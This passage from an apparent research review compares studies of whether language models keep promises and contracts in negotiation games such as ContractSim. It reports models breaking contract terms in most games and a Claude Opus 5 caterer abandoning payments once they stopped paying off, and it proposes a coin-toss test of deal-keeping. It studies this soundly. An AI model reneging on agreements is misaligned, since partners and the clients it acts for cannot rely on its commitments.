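| **Tang and colleagues** | The model | Nothing | 46% of replies by small models, 4% by GPT-6.1 Sol |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one term in 90% of games, but it failed to comply on only 17% of individual payments. The 17% is far below the 57% in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where each model had just one announcement to keep or break. Models in ContractSim also had a reason to keep paying during most of the contract, because the food would otherwise stop.

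The first three studies told the models to maximise their payoffs. None included a version in which the model acted for a client with no instruction about payoffs or promises. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems, and the same caution applies to the other two studies.

The promises also differed from ordinary contracts. In the two studies of announcements, nobody had agreed to give anything in return. ContractSim had real exchanges, but in its main performance tests no model carried out a contract it had negotiated itself, and no two models performed a contract together. A model might act differently towards a partner it had just negotiated with.

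None of the four studies gave models a coin-flip deal and observed what the loser did. In ContractSim, chance affected prices, deliveries and spoilage, but never determined who owed what. The closest case was a caterer whose ingredients turned out to be expensive. The Claude Opus 5 caterer that stopped when its remaining payments no longer covered its costs faced a choice similar to that of the loser in a multi-plan deal, except that the caterer had already received something under the contract.

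In a fairly simple direct test, two models could agree to the robots' multi-plan deal, see the result of the coin toss, and then choose whether to work. The same models could also toss a coin for the right of way in Chicken, where the loser does better by yielding anyway. If they kept the Chicken deal but abandoned the robots' deal, self-interest alone could explain their behaviour. If the loser of the robots' toss also did its 2 units of work, with no later dealings between the models and no instruction to honour the deal, its own payoff could not explain why.
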